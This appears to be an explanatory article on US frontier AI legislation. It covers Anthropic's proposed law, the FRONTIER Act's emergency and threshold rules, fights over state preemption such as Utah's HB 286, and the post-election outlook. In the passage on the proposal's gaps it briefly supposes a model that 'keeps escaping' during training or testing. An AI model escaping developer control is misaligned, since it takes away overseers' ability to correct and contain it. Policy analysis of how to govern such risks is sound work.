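Anthropic published a proposal for a stricter law alongside Amodei's essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would also cover well-funded startups with few customers, which escape most of SB 53's duties.

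The proposal concentrates on four risks:

- biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

This list is narrower than SB 53's in one respect, because it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The duties are much heavier. A developer would have to publish a report every six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted report, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review of whether the developer had judged the risk correctly. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework.

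Anthropic then offers several ways to block a dangerous model. In the main one, a government agency looks for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

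The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Legislators could require it to go to court for each remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk, a limit Anthropic calls "cabined discretion". Suppose an evaluator calls a new model from Larkspur, the fictional developer, safe, but the agency's scientists think it could help someone start an epidemic. Under this limit, the agency could do nothing if the evaluator was qualified and had full access. That would protect Larkspur from a hostile official, but it would also stop the agency from correcting an evaluator's mistake.

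The proposal predates the summer's incidents, which exposed two gaps in it. Like SB 53, it makes a loss of control reportable only if the model kills or injures someone. Its remedies concern deployment, so they might not stop a company from training or testing a model that keeps escaping. The FRONTIER Act would close both gaps by counting any loss of control as an incident and extending its emergency power to development and internal use.

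Anthropic's later draft bill was more cautious because it limited blocking to imminent risks, whereas the June text requires only a significant risk. An agency that must wait until a risk is imminent has much less time to act.

### Devices for adjusting a rule

Legislators can write a rule so that it changes without a whole new statute. Each method can act too late or go too far.

| Device | Example | How it could act too late | How it could go too far |
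|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled review** | Anthropic would have an agency review yearly which developers the law covers | A new danger appears just after a review | Companies face new criteria every year, even when the evidence has not changed |
| **Agency rulemaking** | Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official sets the minimum contents of safety frameworks | Drafting, public comment and lawsuits take months or years | Officials add duties that legislators never intended |
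| **Capability trigger** | Anthropic suggests that one might eventually be needed alongside the compute threshold | Tests miss the capability, or a developer avoids looking for it | The trigger restricts a useful model, such as one that finds flaws for defenders |
| **Expiry date** | The June draft of the federal bill would have lapsed in part after three years | States cannot respond until their power returns | Legislators accept harsh rules as temporary, then renew them out of habit |
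| **Court-enforced remedy** | Anthropic's agency could have to sue before blocking a model | People keep using the model during the lawsuit | A judge without technical knowledge approves whatever the agency asks for |

Under the FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an official must review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and may raise them but not lower them. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The power to raise the compute threshold is useful because, if frontier training compute doubles every six months, it would grow 32-fold in two and a half years. But reasoning methods and distillation are making smaller models more capable, and only Congress could extend the law to those models.

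The bill is more flexible about how outsiders test models. An organisation that wants a licence to assess the largest developers must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. If its methods become obsolete, the government must revoke its licence. This could prevent the empty testing that Amodei calls "safety theater", if officials can tell when a method has stopped working.

In an emergency, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act before a court reviews the decision. Suppose the Secretary orders Larkspur to withdraw its new model on March 1. Larkspur applies for a hearing on March 11, and the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. The order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings. If the model earned $40 million a month, Larkspur would lose about $60 million in sales by April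 15. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the first order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the first order lapse instead, a court might never decide whether it was justified.

Anthropic's court procedure would make such an abuse harder, but it could leave a dangerous model in use for longer. The FRONTIER Act would protect developers differently, by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not get around the bill's deadlines by using another power on the same grounds.

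### Who may tighten the rule

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines which legislatures can respond to new evidence. Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and California later decides that models above 10^25 are dangerous. California can regulate those models itself if the federal law allows stricter state rules, but otherwise it has to persuade Congress to lower the threshold.

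On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the opposition to state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

The administration then tried to discourage state laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal funding. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress for the national standard that the order could not create. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast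 reports.

Utah's HB 286 shows how much pressure the White House could exert without any such authority. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, as well as child-protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Companies would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to the state, and whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

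The bill cleared a House committee unanimously. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate, calling the bill "unfixable", and it later died in the senate. The letter may not have been the only reason. Fiefia's voters did not punish him for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

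### From a freeze to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left states free to regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning their standards would move into federal law and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

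Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, warning that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. The draft's supporters included two trade associations for technology companies, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

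In July the sponsors narrowed the clause, so the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Other state rules would stand, including those that protect minors or govern a state's own use of AI.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that the clause is aimed at closely related laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the word "new" in the clause might suggest that existing laws would survive, and a court might have to decide whether they do.

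The July bill also dropped the preemption clause's expiry date. In the June draft, the freeze on state laws and the federal duties on transparency and auditing would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July clause would last until Congress repealed it. Since federal officials could not lower the compute threshold either, only Congress could have extended these duties to smaller models, and it had just spent years failing to pass its first frontier AI law.

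On November 19 Trahan proposed a floor instead, so that more protective state laws would stand. This would let states respond to new evidence, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose federal law required incident reports within three days and a yearly audit, while a state required reports within one day and no audit. The state's law would be stricter on reporting and weaker on audits. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

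### Uniformity and adaptability

Schruers, who wants a single national approach, warned the December panel that states might define AI products differently. Supporters of this view can point to the 1,134 state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. But most of those laws have little to do with frontier developers, and the state frontier laws largely match each other.

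Fiefia, on the same panel, defended the states as places to test different approaches. For example, only Illinois requires audits. If Congress had already imposed a ceiling, then from 2028 onward nobody would be able to learn whether compulsory audits work. Fiefia also criticised the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

To combine the two aims, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Courts would then resolve any direct contradictions between federal and state requirements in the usual way. Anthropic took a similar position in June. It opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and even then would limit preemption to the specific duties the federal law covers.

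One drawback of a floor is that a developer selling across the country has to satisfy the strictest large state, so one legislature's mistake can become a national rule. This matters little when the rule only requires publishing a document, but much more when it lets a state block a model's release, because the developer might have to withdraw the model everywhere to satisfy that state. The case for a single national authority is therefore stronger for blocking models than for disclosure. Fiefia accepts part of this argument, since he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

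### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though that doesn't show which rules they want. An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Hendrix, found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This makes a public backlash against stricter rules seem less likely, but people may feel differently once a law affects products they use.

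The new majorities make a federal ceiling less likely. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post, has said he would reject one. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would set a federal floor instead. Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte.

A strict law would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would be four short. If Trump vetoed the law, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

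Congress has also moved slowly even with both parties involved. The sponsors split the rest of their June draft into 11 bills, which cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

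The states will therefore probably act first. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. The White House could object again, but no federal statute will prevent Utah from passing it unless Congress enacts one first.
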